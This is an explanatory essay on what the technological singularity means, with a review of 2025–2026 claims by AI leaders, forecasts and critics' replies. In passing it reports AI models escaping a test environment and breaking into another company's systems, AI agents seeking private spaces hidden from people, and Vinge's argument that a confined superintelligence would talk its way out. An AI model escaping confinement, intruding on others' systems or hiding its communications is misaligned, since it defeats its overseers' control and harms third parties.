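# The technological singularity: what it would take to say it has begun

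## What "the singularity" has meant since the 1950s

The technological singularity is a supposed point in history when accelerating technology, especially machines more intelligent than people, would bring changes unlike any before. Since 2025, prominent people in AI have said it has already begun.

Whether they are right depends on what they mean by "the singularity", and people have never agreed on what it means. Mathematicians and physicists were the first to use the word. A mathematician applied it to human history in the 1950s, and a science-fiction writer gave it its present meaning in the 1980s. By the 2000s it had so many meanings that people began to publish lists of them.

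### The mathematical point and the black hole

In mathematics a singularity is a point where a formula stops giving finite values. Take 1/(10 − t), with t in years. Its value is 0.1 in year 0, 1 in year 9 and 100 a few days before year 10. At year 10 it has no value, because that would require dividing by zero. The SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* entry begins with this sense, describing a curve that veers off towards infinity and results that cease to mean anything physical. Mathematicians also use the word for milder cases. A graph with a sharp corner has a singularity there, because the line has no single slope at that point. Singularity Weblog's *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* includes this sense among the ordinary dictionary ones.

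In physics, the standard example is the centre of a black hole, where, according to theory, density and the curvature of space-time become infinite, or at least stop making sense as quantities. An event horizon surrounds the centre. Nothing, including light, can escape from inside this boundary, so nobody outside can observe what happens there.

The mathematical image and the black hole image lead to different ideas of history. People who start from the mathematics look for a quantity that grows along a curve and the year past which the curve cannot continue. The black hole stands for a boundary that people cannot see past before they cross it and cannot come back from afterward.

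Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science-fiction writer who gave the word its present use, drew on both physics and mathematics. In notes for a talk, Vinge (2005) explained that he had taken from physics the idea of a place where the rules change and the far side is harder to know, and from mathematics the loss of some regularity, which need not involve anything becoming infinite. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, complained that the word has led people to assume an actual mathematical infinity and then dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

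### Von Neumann's conversation

The earliest known use of "singularity" in connection with technology and history is in an obituary of John von Neumann, who did founding work in game theory and the theory of computing. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, written for the American Mathematical Society, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. Ulam wrote that these gave the appearance of "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form.

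The whole account is one sentence of paraphrase, with no date for the conversation and no explanation of what would cause the break. In a letter to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) said he had written the first draft hurriedly to meet a deadline, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on the exact wording.

Just before the remark, Ulam quotes von Neumann's worry that humanity might lose its present curiosity about science and turn to entirely different things. Just after it, he writes that von Neumann's huge knowledge of history shaped his forecasts by "a sort of analytic continuation", a mathematical method of extending a function beyond the region where it was first known. Such an extension can fail at a singularity. An essential singularity is the most erratic kind, because the function comes near every possible value however close to that point you look. If von Neumann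 meant the phrase technically, he was talking about a point past which nobody could extrapolate from history. Ulam doesn't indicate whether he did, and the passage doesn't mention machines smarter than people.

### Vinge's version

The idea of superhuman machines developed separately from the word "singularity". In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". Vinge later connected that idea with the word "singularity".

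Vernor Vinge said in a 2001 interview, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, that he first used the term "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. In January 1983 he published a piece of about 900 words in the magazine *Omni*, which he lists in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as his first attempt at the subject in print. He wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition as "impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". As evidence, he said that science fiction writers could no longer set a realistic story among the stars, and that they had to put a nuclear war between the present and any future more than a century away to keep that future intelligible.

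The longer statement came ten years later, at a symposium that a NASA research centre co-sponsored. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, named four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people;
- large computer networks that, together with their users, wake up as a single superhuman entity;
- links between people and computers so close that one could reasonably call the users superhuman;
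- biological improvement of the human brain.

All but the biological route depend largely on better hardware. Because hardware had been improving steadily for decades, he concluded that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years. A friend had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making the same prediction for thirty years, so he gave specific dates: he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. In notes for a 2010 talk, Vinge (2010) kept to that range, which has not yet ended.

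Unlike von Neumann, who he thought had ordinary progress in mind, Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he thought, people would merely get more technical riches than they could absorb. He compared the change to the rise of humans among the animals. Animals adapt at about the speed of natural selection, whereas people can try things out in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such trials faster still, he argued, would put people roughly where the animals are now.

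He also doubted that anyone could hold the process back, because every advance in automation gives an economic or military edge, and a country that banned the work would only ensure that somebody else got there first. To argue that confining the machine would fail, he asked readers to imagine being locked up by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, he argued, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also lead to escape.

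Vinge's 1993 essay is useful now because it describes what people should expect to see as the singularity approaches. He expected automation to replace increasingly high-level jobs until there was true technological unemployment. Radical ideas would become commonplace ever faster; he thought the lag had already shrunk from decades to about eighteen months, though he admitted he might just be losing his imagination with age. The trouble science-fiction writers had imagining the future would spread to other creative work. The singularity itself would probably surprise even the researchers who set it off.

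Each of these signs is weak on its own. Automation had been spreading to more skilled jobs for decades before 1993, so its continued spread cannot show when the singularity began. Vinge gave sharper signs that the singularity was not coming. In that case, he expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s because engineers would fail to automate increasingly complex chip design, leaving very powerful machines but nothing that ever woke up. *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) added ever more spectacular failures of large software projects, falling demand for chips that nobody could exploit, and, in 2040, old nerds in retirement homes asking what had happened to the singularity.

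### The word gets out

The word's meaning shifted as more people used it, as dated quotations in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction show. A 1989 story by Marc Stiegler defines a singularity as a time when technology changes so fast that the effort of keeping up overwhelms people. That definition doesn't require a superhuman mind, and many people who felt overwhelmed could have said it was met at any time since. In 1994 a science-fiction magazine was already joking about an illness whose victims talk excitedly of the Singularity and call microelectronics a doomed industry. A 1997 book by Damien Broderick predicted an unprecedented upheaval around 2050, or maybe 2030. By 2011 *The New Yorker* was defining the singularity as the moment when AI becomes at least as strong as humankind, a lower bar than Vinge's.

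The inventor Ray Kurzweil reached the largest audience with his 2005 bestseller, *The Singularity Is Near*. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes his definition: "a future period" in which technological change is so fast and so deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. Films also shaped what the public took the word to mean. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for the Sapience Project, a think tank, found that much of the public had come to associate it with a robot uprising like the one in *The Terminator*. Nearly all careful writers on the subject reject that scenario. Those who worry about superintelligent machines fear that the machines would be indifferent to people rather than hate them.

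### Sorting the meanings

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI writer who advocates the intelligence-explosion view, got tired of seeing all this "mashed up into Singularity paste". He set out three schools of thought in a post on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), formerly the Singularity Institute. Each school has a core claim and a stronger one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
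|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Progress follows smooth curves, and one can predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive |
| Event horizon | Minds smarter than people will produce a future different in kind | Nobody less intelligent than those minds can predict that future at all |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can make themselves, or their successors, smarter still | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, up to the limits of physics |

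Although the core claims support one another, the strong claims conflict. Suppose a forecaster extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099. On the event-horizon view, such a forecast is impossible because the forecaster is trying to outguess a superior mind. On the intelligence-explosion view, the forecast is far too low because progress would by then run at the speed of transistors instead of neurons.

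If a technology keeps improving along the same smooth curve, that is good evidence for the accelerating-change school. It is also evidence that no explosion has started, since an explosion would bend the curve upward. People who agree on the data can therefore disagree about whether the singularity has begun.

Sandberg, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, counted nine meanings in the literature. Alongside Yudkowsky's three, he listed technology that speeds up its own improvement, the emergence of superintelligence by itself, a shift to new forms of organisation (posthumans succeeding humans, for instance), and a crisis that breaks out when the world becomes too complex and interconnected to stay stable. He also listed infinite progress in finite time, which he thought hardly anyone believes in. The strangest meaning is the inflexion point, the moment on an S-shaped curve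 when growth is fastest and starts to slow. Anyone who uses this definition should announce the singularity when progress begins to slow. Yudkowsky dismissed it because it comes with no argument and gives nobody a reason to care about the moment it picks out.

Sandberg reduced the nine to three main groups, much the same as Yudkowsky's. He also describes a simple model in which steady progress looks like an explosion. Human intelligence stays constant, while machine intelligence grows by the same amount each year. People are bad at telling apart minds far below their own, so for a long time the machines seem to stand still. Then the machines reach the narrow range in which people differ from one another, and within a short time they surpass everyone.

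Ihor Kendiukhov, an economist by affiliation, made the same distinction more formally in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020). He defines a weak singularity as machine intelligence exceeding human intelligence, which can happen even if progress is steady or slowing. In a strong singularity, machine intelligence A approaches infinity at a finite date n (A(t) → ∞ as t → n). He prefers the strong definition because it is precise and avoids disputes over how to measure intelligence, since a value that passes every limit also passes any threshold a reader might choose. He grants that physics forbids a strong singularity, so nobody will ever observe one, but one could observe the steadily rising growth rate that would lead up to it.

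After years of conferences and an edited book of essays with critics' replies, Eden concluded that all careful accounts of a singularity occurring by the middle of this century share superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity. Eden reports that the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts the first two but rejects discontinuity, arguing that on a cosmic scale there is no reason to rank this step above the earlier emergence of other complex systems. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a philosophical paper that builds on the work of Eden and his colleagues, in effect requires anyone predicting a singularity to name a quantity, claim that its growth will accelerate, and claim that the acceleration will lead to a discontinuity in human history. A good deal of talk about the singularity fails to meet the first requirement because the speaker never names a quantity.

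Eden also found that people use "singularity" for two quite different scenarios. In one, software becomes superintelligent and may threaten human existence. In the other, people merge with their technology, become superintelligent themselves, and escape disease and ageing. Vinge's four routes had covered both. The claims made since 2025 come from people in AI and are mostly about software.

### Event, metaphor or religion

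Sandberg notes that some critics would drop the term altogether, partly because "singularity" suggests a single point in time. Kurzweil calls it a period, and *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Steinhart, Pearce and colleagues, 2013) calls it "an event or phase". Vinge addressed this problem by distinguishing hard and soft takeoffs. In a hard takeoff, the transition takes perhaps less than 100 hours and gives no obvious warning. A soft takeoff takes years, and Vinge expected that people might debate exactly when it began and ended.

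Anyone who says today that the singularity has begun must mean a soft takeoff, since a hard one would be over before anyone could announce it. If a soft takeoff has no clear starting point, a claim that it has started can be sincere and still very hard to refute, which is a reason to insist that the claim come with stated conditions for when it would be true.

The physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, whom both Sandberg and Kendiukhov quote, hold that singularities are idealisations that never occur in nature. When a formula runs to infinity, they take it as a warning that some abrupt change of regime lies ahead and that the formula will stop applying. On this reading, the mathematical singularity is a feature of the model. The black hole is an even looser analogy. The SF Encyclopedia records the argument that earlier versions of our own culture could never have predicted today's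 life among phones and networks, so some version of the singularity has already happened. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it mostly shows that unpredictability alone is a poor test, since nearly every century would pass it.

Some critics dismiss the singularity as a religious belief. A character in Ken MacLeod's 1998 novel *The Cassini Division* calls it "the Rapture for nerds", after the moment when, some Christians believe, the faithful will rise to meet Christ at the end of the age. The phrase caught on. A variant appeared in the first line of the opening article of *The Singularity* (2008), a special report by the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, though the article's writer, Glenn Zorpette, went on to treat the idea as more than science fiction. In the same issue, Nordmann (2008) complained in *Singular Simplicity* that the idea is so bold that people fail to doubt it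 as they should. Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* presents Yudkowsky's views on machines and a geneticist's belief in the resurrection as examples of smart people believing preposterous things.

Yudkowsky replies that the religious reading is a fourth meaning, which people invent after reading a blog post about a newspaper article and missing the three interesting ones. Vinge said more mildly that one of his paths to the singularity, tiny networked sensors in every object, resembled animism if it resembled any religion. Religious analogies of many kinds come up because the technology touches the deepest questions about mind.

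Critics who call the singularity a religious idea can point to Vinge's 1993 essay, which includes immortality, benevolent gods and a wish to become one of them. That material belongs mostly to the scenario in which people themselves are transformed, which is where the criticism fits best. The criticism is much weaker against the claim that software will soon outdo people, or that it already speeds up its own development. Some people may hold such a claim for religious reasons, but others can check it without sharing those reasons.

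### The terms, and five criteria

To check whether the singularity has begun, we first need to define some terms. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across the full range of intellectual work, though definitions vary. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people in practically every intellectual field. Vinge's distinction between a human-like mind that runs very fast and a mind of a higher kind is still useful. He suggested that speed alone has limits, since a dog's mind could run for a thousand years without reaching a single human insight.

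Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI builds better AI, which then builds better AI still. If the process keeps speeding up, it counts as an intelligence explosion. Many writers now use "singularity" to mean an intelligence explosion, as Chalmers (2010) observed in *The Singularity*, and *Intelligence explosion*, an entry on a forum for effective altruists, gives the two terms as synonyms. Recursive self-improvement does not require AGI. Kendiukhov points out that an AI less intelligent than people overall could still be better than they are at developing AI, and progress could then accelerate before machines matched people's general intelligence.

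A criterion, in what follows, is one condition that would have to hold for the singularity, in one meaning of the word, to have begun. The meanings yield five:

- Growth curves. Some measure of technology has to grow at a percentage rate that itself rises, so that each doubling takes less time than the last. At a constant percentage rate, which is what exponential growth means, no date is special, and the mathematical image has nothing to attach to.
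- Superhuman ability. Machines have to outdo the best people in practically every intellectual field. This was the essence of the matter for Vinge, and it could come about without any acceleration.
- Self-improvement. AI has to do the work of making better AI, and each round has to speed up the next.
- Loss of prediction and control. People can no longer foresee events, because minds greater than theirs shape them, or can no longer reverse what has happened. The bar has to sit well above the ordinary surprises of history.
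- An economic break. Information technology and AI have to cause a sharp and lasting rise in economic growth. Economists tend to prefer this meaning: William Nordhaus, whose tests of the idea Kendiukhov reviews, takes the singularity to be a marked acceleration of growth, which one can look for in statistics that governments already collect.

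## Who says it has begun, who says it is near and who disputes both

Most people who say the singularity has begun run AI companies. They seldom say which meaning of the term they intend, so readers usually have to infer it from what each speaker was reacting to at the time.

### The declarations of 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, posted a single line saying that the singularity was near and that it was unclear which side of it we were on. The line appears in Kikar HaShabbat's *נקודת האל-חזור*, an Israeli news report from a year later.

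In June 2025, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay on his personal blog, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, took the essay's title to mean that Altman expected a slow, or at least slowish, takeoff.

Altman's evidence in the essay was modest. Scientists were reporting that AI made them two or three times as productive, and AI researchers were using AI tools to build better AI. He granted that this differs from a system rewriting its own code without human help, and called it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He also described two other feedback loops, in which income from AI pays for more data centres and robots may one day build more robots. His largest claims were conditional. He wrote that progress would obviously go at a different rate if researchers could do a decade's work in a year or a month.

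Altman's two main images, an event horizon and a curve, don't fit together well. Nobody comes back across an event horizon, but he also wrote that technological progress is "one smooth curve", which always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. An exponential curve looks that way at every date, so somebody could have said the same in 1985. He seems to have had accelerating change in mind, the first of Yudkowsky's three schools, and to have borrowed the event horizon for effect. Some of his predictions can be checked. He expected systems with novel insights in 2026, which this year's results in mathematics have borne out, and thought robots might do real-world tasks in 2027.

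On 4 January 2026, Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, SpaceX and the AI company xAI, declared that 2026 was the year of the singularity, Kikar HaShabbat reported. It was his first such declaration of the year, and he made it in reply to David Holz, the founder of the image-generation company Midjourney. Holz had written that AI coding tools let him finish more projects over one holiday than in the previous ten years.

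Four weeks later Musk was reacting to Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post messages to one another. Some agents swapped tips on automating phones, one complained about its human, and one called for private spaces where people couldn't read what agents wrote. On 31 January Musk called it "just the very early stages of the singularity" (Ma, 2026, *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk*). He added that humanity uses far less than a billionth of the Sun's power, so he may have been measuring progress by energy. He was answering a post by Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI cofounder, who was more careful. Karpathy thought the network resembled a toddler version of the takeover stories in science fiction, but he was sure only that it was a security nightmare. People may also have written or prompted some of the most sensational posts, and even if they didn't, agents chatting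 with one another doesn't meet any of the five criteria.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said on Lex Fridman's podcast on 23 March that he believed AGI had in effect arrived. Shivam's *AI singularity explained* wrongly lists this among the year's singularity declarations. According to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, Huang later dismissed talk of the singularity and of conscious AI as speculative and "made up". His two positions are consistent, because a machine could match people at intellectual work without setting off a singularity.

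On 20 May Demis Hassabis, then the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said that humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity". Shivam reports that he described the current progress of AI agents as a dress rehearsal. Someone in the foothills has started the climb but still has the mountain ahead, so listeners can take the phrase to mean that the singularity has begun or that it hasn't, depending on which they want to hear.

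In July, Musk and Altman both said that the singularity had begun. OpenAI had just disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. On 22 July Musk replied to a post about this and other recent advances with "We are in the Singularity". On 25 July the podcast *Relentless* released an interview in which Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity." According to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), he said that he and his colleagues used to discuss this moment over lunch, not very seriously, and that he expected it to be "hugely positive". He also said that, for the first time in more than a decade, he was thinking about what comes after superintelligence (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, 2026).

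Altman did not tie the remark to any threshold, and elsewhere he has put the obvious thresholds in the future. A month earlier he had said that AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028. The year before, he had suggested that AI would surpass people in every field by 2030, according to the Bulgarian news report *„Чаках това през целия си живот“* (Vesti.bg). So he is best read as saying that the run-up has started, which is much the same as what he wrote in 2025.

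Early in August Google announced that Hassabis would hand over daily management of DeepMind to concentrate on the future of AGI. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, was leaving to found Discovery Loop, a company that plans to automate machine-learning research and to use its system first on its own AI. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* presents these moves as the clearest institutional sign that the people who build AI expect something extraordinary. The moves are good evidence that those people believe what they are saying, but whether they are right depends on whether such companies succeed. Axios notes that people still choose the research goals, validate the results and run the computing. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, avoids the word "singularity" and prefers "the AI exponential".

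On 20 November the Anthropic researcher Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, which he had produced with Claude. Two days later Musk replied to a joke about the hypothesis by Liv Boeree, a commentator on AI. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) quotes his reply in its headline: "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity". He didn't say which model he meant.

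Over eleven months, Musk announced the singularity in response to four different things: a programmer's productive holiday, a network of chatting bots, a month of advances that included a break-in, and a mathematical proof. Only the proof bears directly on superhuman ability. Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, traces versions of Musk's claim back to 2017.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, drew the same lesson from the proof but gave an argument for it, the Hindustan Times reported. Wang regards the Riemann hypothesis as harder than any intellectual feat in human history, and thinks the atomic bomb was a homework problem by comparison. He reasons that if AI can prove it, AI already has the raw intelligence for nearly every other field and is held back there by a lack of context and know-how. He concludes that superintelligence is arriving and that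 models will soon automate all of AI research. Unlike Altman, he is not cheerful about this. He calls it "lazy" to treat superintelligence as inevitable and work only on technical safety, and he opposes any "handover" of society to AI.

Wang's argument is weakest where it infers general ability from success at hard problems. A computer can check every line of a proof, but most work can't be checked this way. Wang partly concedes this when he mentions know-how and context. But if most jobs consist of those, an AI that lacks them has not surpassed people at those jobs, however clever it is.

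### Those who say it is near

People who forecast the near future of AI mostly give a date or a probability for a particular event instead of announcing the singularity. The events differ so much that the dates alone don't show whether two forecasts agree.

Shane Legg, a cofounder of Google DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, has the longest-standing forecast. For nearly two decades he gave even odds of AGI by 2028. On 25 November 2026 he brought the forecast forward, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026).

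The event Legg forecasts is modest. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he defines minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI covers the whole range of human thought, including feats such as new scientific theories and symphonies, and he expected it three to six years after minimal AGI. Superintelligence would come later still. If minimal AGI arrives in 2028 and the spacing holds, full AGI would arrive between 2031 and 2034. Someone could therefore accept all of Legg's numbers and still think the singularity is a decade away.

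The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose scenario *AI 2027* described an intelligence explosion in that year, watches for three milestones inside AI companies. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the first, the automated coder, as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. The second is the superhuman AI researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AIs alone for research than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The third is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is better than top experts at virtually everything and could automate all white-collar work.

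The definition of the superhuman researcher compares machines alone with people alone, so a company could meet it and still do its best work using both.

The group's forecast dates moved closer quickly in 2026. In April its executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines in August. In November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected the superhuman researcher in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows down. They put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Less than three months earlier, Lifland's own median for the superhuman researcher had been about 2030.

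The main cause was a report by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up. They then extended several trends to estimate when AI would become a superhuman researcher. A straight line through the recent growth of "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run, gives the second half of 2027. The growing share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI handles gives late 2027, and the speed-up that staff say they get from AI gives mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7 figure, has a median of February 2027, though the date moves back when the runs must also match a lower estimate for May.

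These methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, since most use data from or about one company. The group's own model is also a reason for caution. In August, even under Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, the chance of a 1.7-times speed-up by November was less than 4%, so either the model or the observation may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues mostly blame the model. They may be right, but outsiders can't easily examine the observation, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's report, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

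Others who read the METR report moved in the same direction, though not always as far. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on OpenAI's board, saw a reasonable chance that within six months AI would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow a government. Mother Jones describes forecasts of a government overthrow that soon as outliers even among people who worry about AI for a living. The AI blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of the superhuman researcher arriving in 2027 at a little under 50%, and suspects that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a serious possibility.

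Before giving any dates, Zvi asks which event a forecast is about. It could be when AI will have a certain ability, when it will affect the physical world, when people will drop out of AI research, when their decisions will stop mattering, when AI will visibly be in charge, or when everyone will be dead. Lifland wrote that humanity might lose control of its future within three to twelve months. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" replied that some people use such phrases to mean extinction, while others mean a gradual loss of influence. Zvi also doubts that self-improvement will have an exact starting time. He thinks it will still make sense to say that it has clearly begun once people are less and less involved and each advance brings the next one sooner.

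Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, wrote in May that an AI able to develop its own successor might come soon. He says in *Import AI 458* (Clark, 2026) that such an AI would start recursive self-improvement and utterly transform the economy. So in his view, recursive self-improvement had not yet started two months before Altman announced that we were in the singularity.

The largest survey of researchers points to a much later date. In 2023, 2,778 researchers collectively gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at every task by 2047, a figure Vesti.bg still quoted in 2026. Much has happened since they answered, and researchers have tended to expect too little progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that most groups except AI company leaders underestimated progress over the previous eighteen months. The survey is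 therefore more useful for measuring how far opinion has moved than for showing what researchers think now.

The table below matches each event to the criterion it would help to satisfy.

| Event | Forecast | Criterion it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do the cognitive tasks most people do | Legg: 50% by 2028, before he brought the forecast forward in November 2026 | None by itself, since matching most people is not outdoing the best |
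| A company would choose AI researchers over the best people working without AI | AI Futures Project: likely in 2027; Zvi: a little under 50% in 2027 | Self-improvement, though each round would still have to speed up the next |
| AI beats top experts at virtually everything | AI Futures Project: 35–65% before 2028 | Superhuman ability |
| AI surpasses people in every field | Altman: by 2030 | Superhuman ability |
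| AI outperforms people at every task | Surveyed researchers in 2023: 50% by 2047 | Superhuman ability, and more, since some tasks are physical |

None of these is a forecast of the singularity in the sense of a lasting economic break. An AI that could do all white-collar work would presumably affect growth a great deal, but the timing would depend on how fast companies adopted it.

### Those who dispute it

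Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, has made the most complete case against the declarations. He wrote it in the summer of 2026, soon after Altman's podcast. His first complaint is that none of the executives has defined the word. He then goes through several definitions himself and finds that each fails:

- If the singularity means growth beyond human control, people can still switch the machines off, and mostly choose not to out of greed.
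- If it means merging with AI through brain implants, as Kurzweil has said, nobody has done so.
- If it means that we can't see into the future at all, he doesn't think we are there yet either.
- If it means Good's ultraintelligent machine, which far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, he finds the idea that we have one laughable.

Marcus tests Good's version with ten tasks from a bet he made with Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI. By his count, AI could do at most two of them. He made that count before the autumn's results in mathematics, so it may need revising, although progress in one field would not cover all ten tasks. He also points to companies that boast of replacing staff with AI and then quietly hire people again.

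Marcus disputes both the claim that the singularity has begun and the claim that it is near. He doubts that our descendants will look back on any single moment as the singularity, because intelligence has many dimensions and progress along them is uneven. He accepts that superintelligence may come some day, but probably not in this decade. He still calls Hassabis's "foothills" the safer thing to say.

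Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney raise a more basic objection in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI* (2026). They argue that the models OpenAI sells can't change while they run. Training sets a model's billions of internal numbers, or weights, which then stay fixed. The model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so. To make it smarter, people have to start another training run, with new data, tens of thousands of chips and a great deal of energy. Riemer and Peter accept that models help by writing code and generating training data, but only within a process that people have started.

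They also object to the word "surpass", because it assumes that people and machines can be ranked on a single scale. Human intelligence belongs to a living body that has needs and learns constantly from what it does. A model can draft a contract better than nearly all people and be hopeless at things any child can do, so they think it makes no sense to ask which is more intelligent.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, made a similar point in reply to Musk's November post. El Cronista reported his remark that we apparently have superintelligence but still no car that can drive itself anywhere in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about twenty hours. This is a fair objection to loose talk of superintelligence, but it has less force against definitions like Good's, which cover only intellectual work. How quickly teenagers learn matters more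 here than the driving itself, because it suggests that people still learn new things with far less practice than AI needs.

Several others who rejected Altman's claim in July take the prospect of a singularity seriously. They gave their comments to Business Insider, and Shivam collected them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said he didn't believe the threshold had been met and thought Altman didn't either, citing Altman's own date of March 2028. Roman Yampolskiy, of the University of Louisville, said: "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose work did much to make superintelligence a serious subject, saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement. He said today's systems can't keep learning on the job and, in a comparison quoted by The Week, likened working with one to having a brilliant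 recruit for whom it is always the first day.

Russell disputes only that the singularity has begun, so his "no" in July is weak evidence about the future. In September he compared people trying to imagine the danger from superintelligence to chimpanzees trying to understand nuclear weapons, according to NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*. He wants developers to prove that a system is safe before they may release it, and thinks that merely slowing down is like driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60.

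Ajay Agrawal, an economist at the University of Toronto, argued that AI systems don't want anything and that any purpose they show comes from whoever set their objectives. Brian Jackson, of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group, made much the same point about the Hugging Face break-in. He thought a real singularity would include AI that sets its own goals and can sustain itself, but OpenAI could still shut these models down. Of the people Business Insider asked, only James Barrat, who has written for years about the dangers of AI, agreed with Altman. He thought the break-in showed that AI was already out of our control.

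Others accept that AI will change the world but deny that the change will be a runaway process. The best-known version of this view is "AI as normal technology", which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out in 2025. They expect AI to resemble electricity or the internet, with large effects that take decades because people and institutions adopt technology slowly. Such critics gained some support in November, when OpenAI published data on its own research. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI found only a small increase in its rate of progress, on a measure similar to the one behind METR's doubling at Anthropic. The critics also point out that recent gains came with enormous increases in money and computing power, which may not continue.

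The writer Ramez Naam disputes forecasts of imminent superintelligence in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Such forecasts often start from METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The tasks need answers that a computer can mark, which favours well-defined work. Naam compares the forecasts with new data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI, and finds that models manage far shorter tasks in real work. At a stricter standard of 80% success, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the *AI 2027* scenario or METR's trend would predict. He argues that the gap is widening.

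### How each side answers the other

People who say the singularity has begun have a good answer to Riemer and Peter's point about fixed weights. Good's argument was about machines that design better machines, and it doesn't require a machine to alter itself while running. If one model does the research that produces a better model, the first model's weights can stay fixed.

Some programs do rewrite part of themselves. In 2025 a team from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, with the researcher Jeff Clune, published one called the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Kahn described at the time. The program takes a coding test, reads the logs of its performance, makes one change to its own code and takes the test again. It keeps every working version, including those that score worse than the version they came from, so that later attempts can branch off from any of them. After 80 generations its score on a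 standard benchmark had risen from 20% to 50%. It rewrote the software around a language model, and the changes still helped when the researchers swapped in a different model. Riemer and Peter could reply that the model itself stayed the same and that people set up the whole exercise. The second reply is better, because the self-improvement criterion depends on how much of the loop still needs people, and at present much of it does.

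People and machines can be compared one field at a time, by counting the fields in which machines do better, so the lack of a single scale of intelligence is less of a problem than it looks. Riemer and Peter make such a comparison themselves when they say that models outperform nearly all of us at drafting contracts. Agrawal and Jackson seem to suppose that an intelligence explosion requires machines with goals of their own, but a machine could design a better machine because somebody told it to. Such goals would matter for whether people lose control of the machines.

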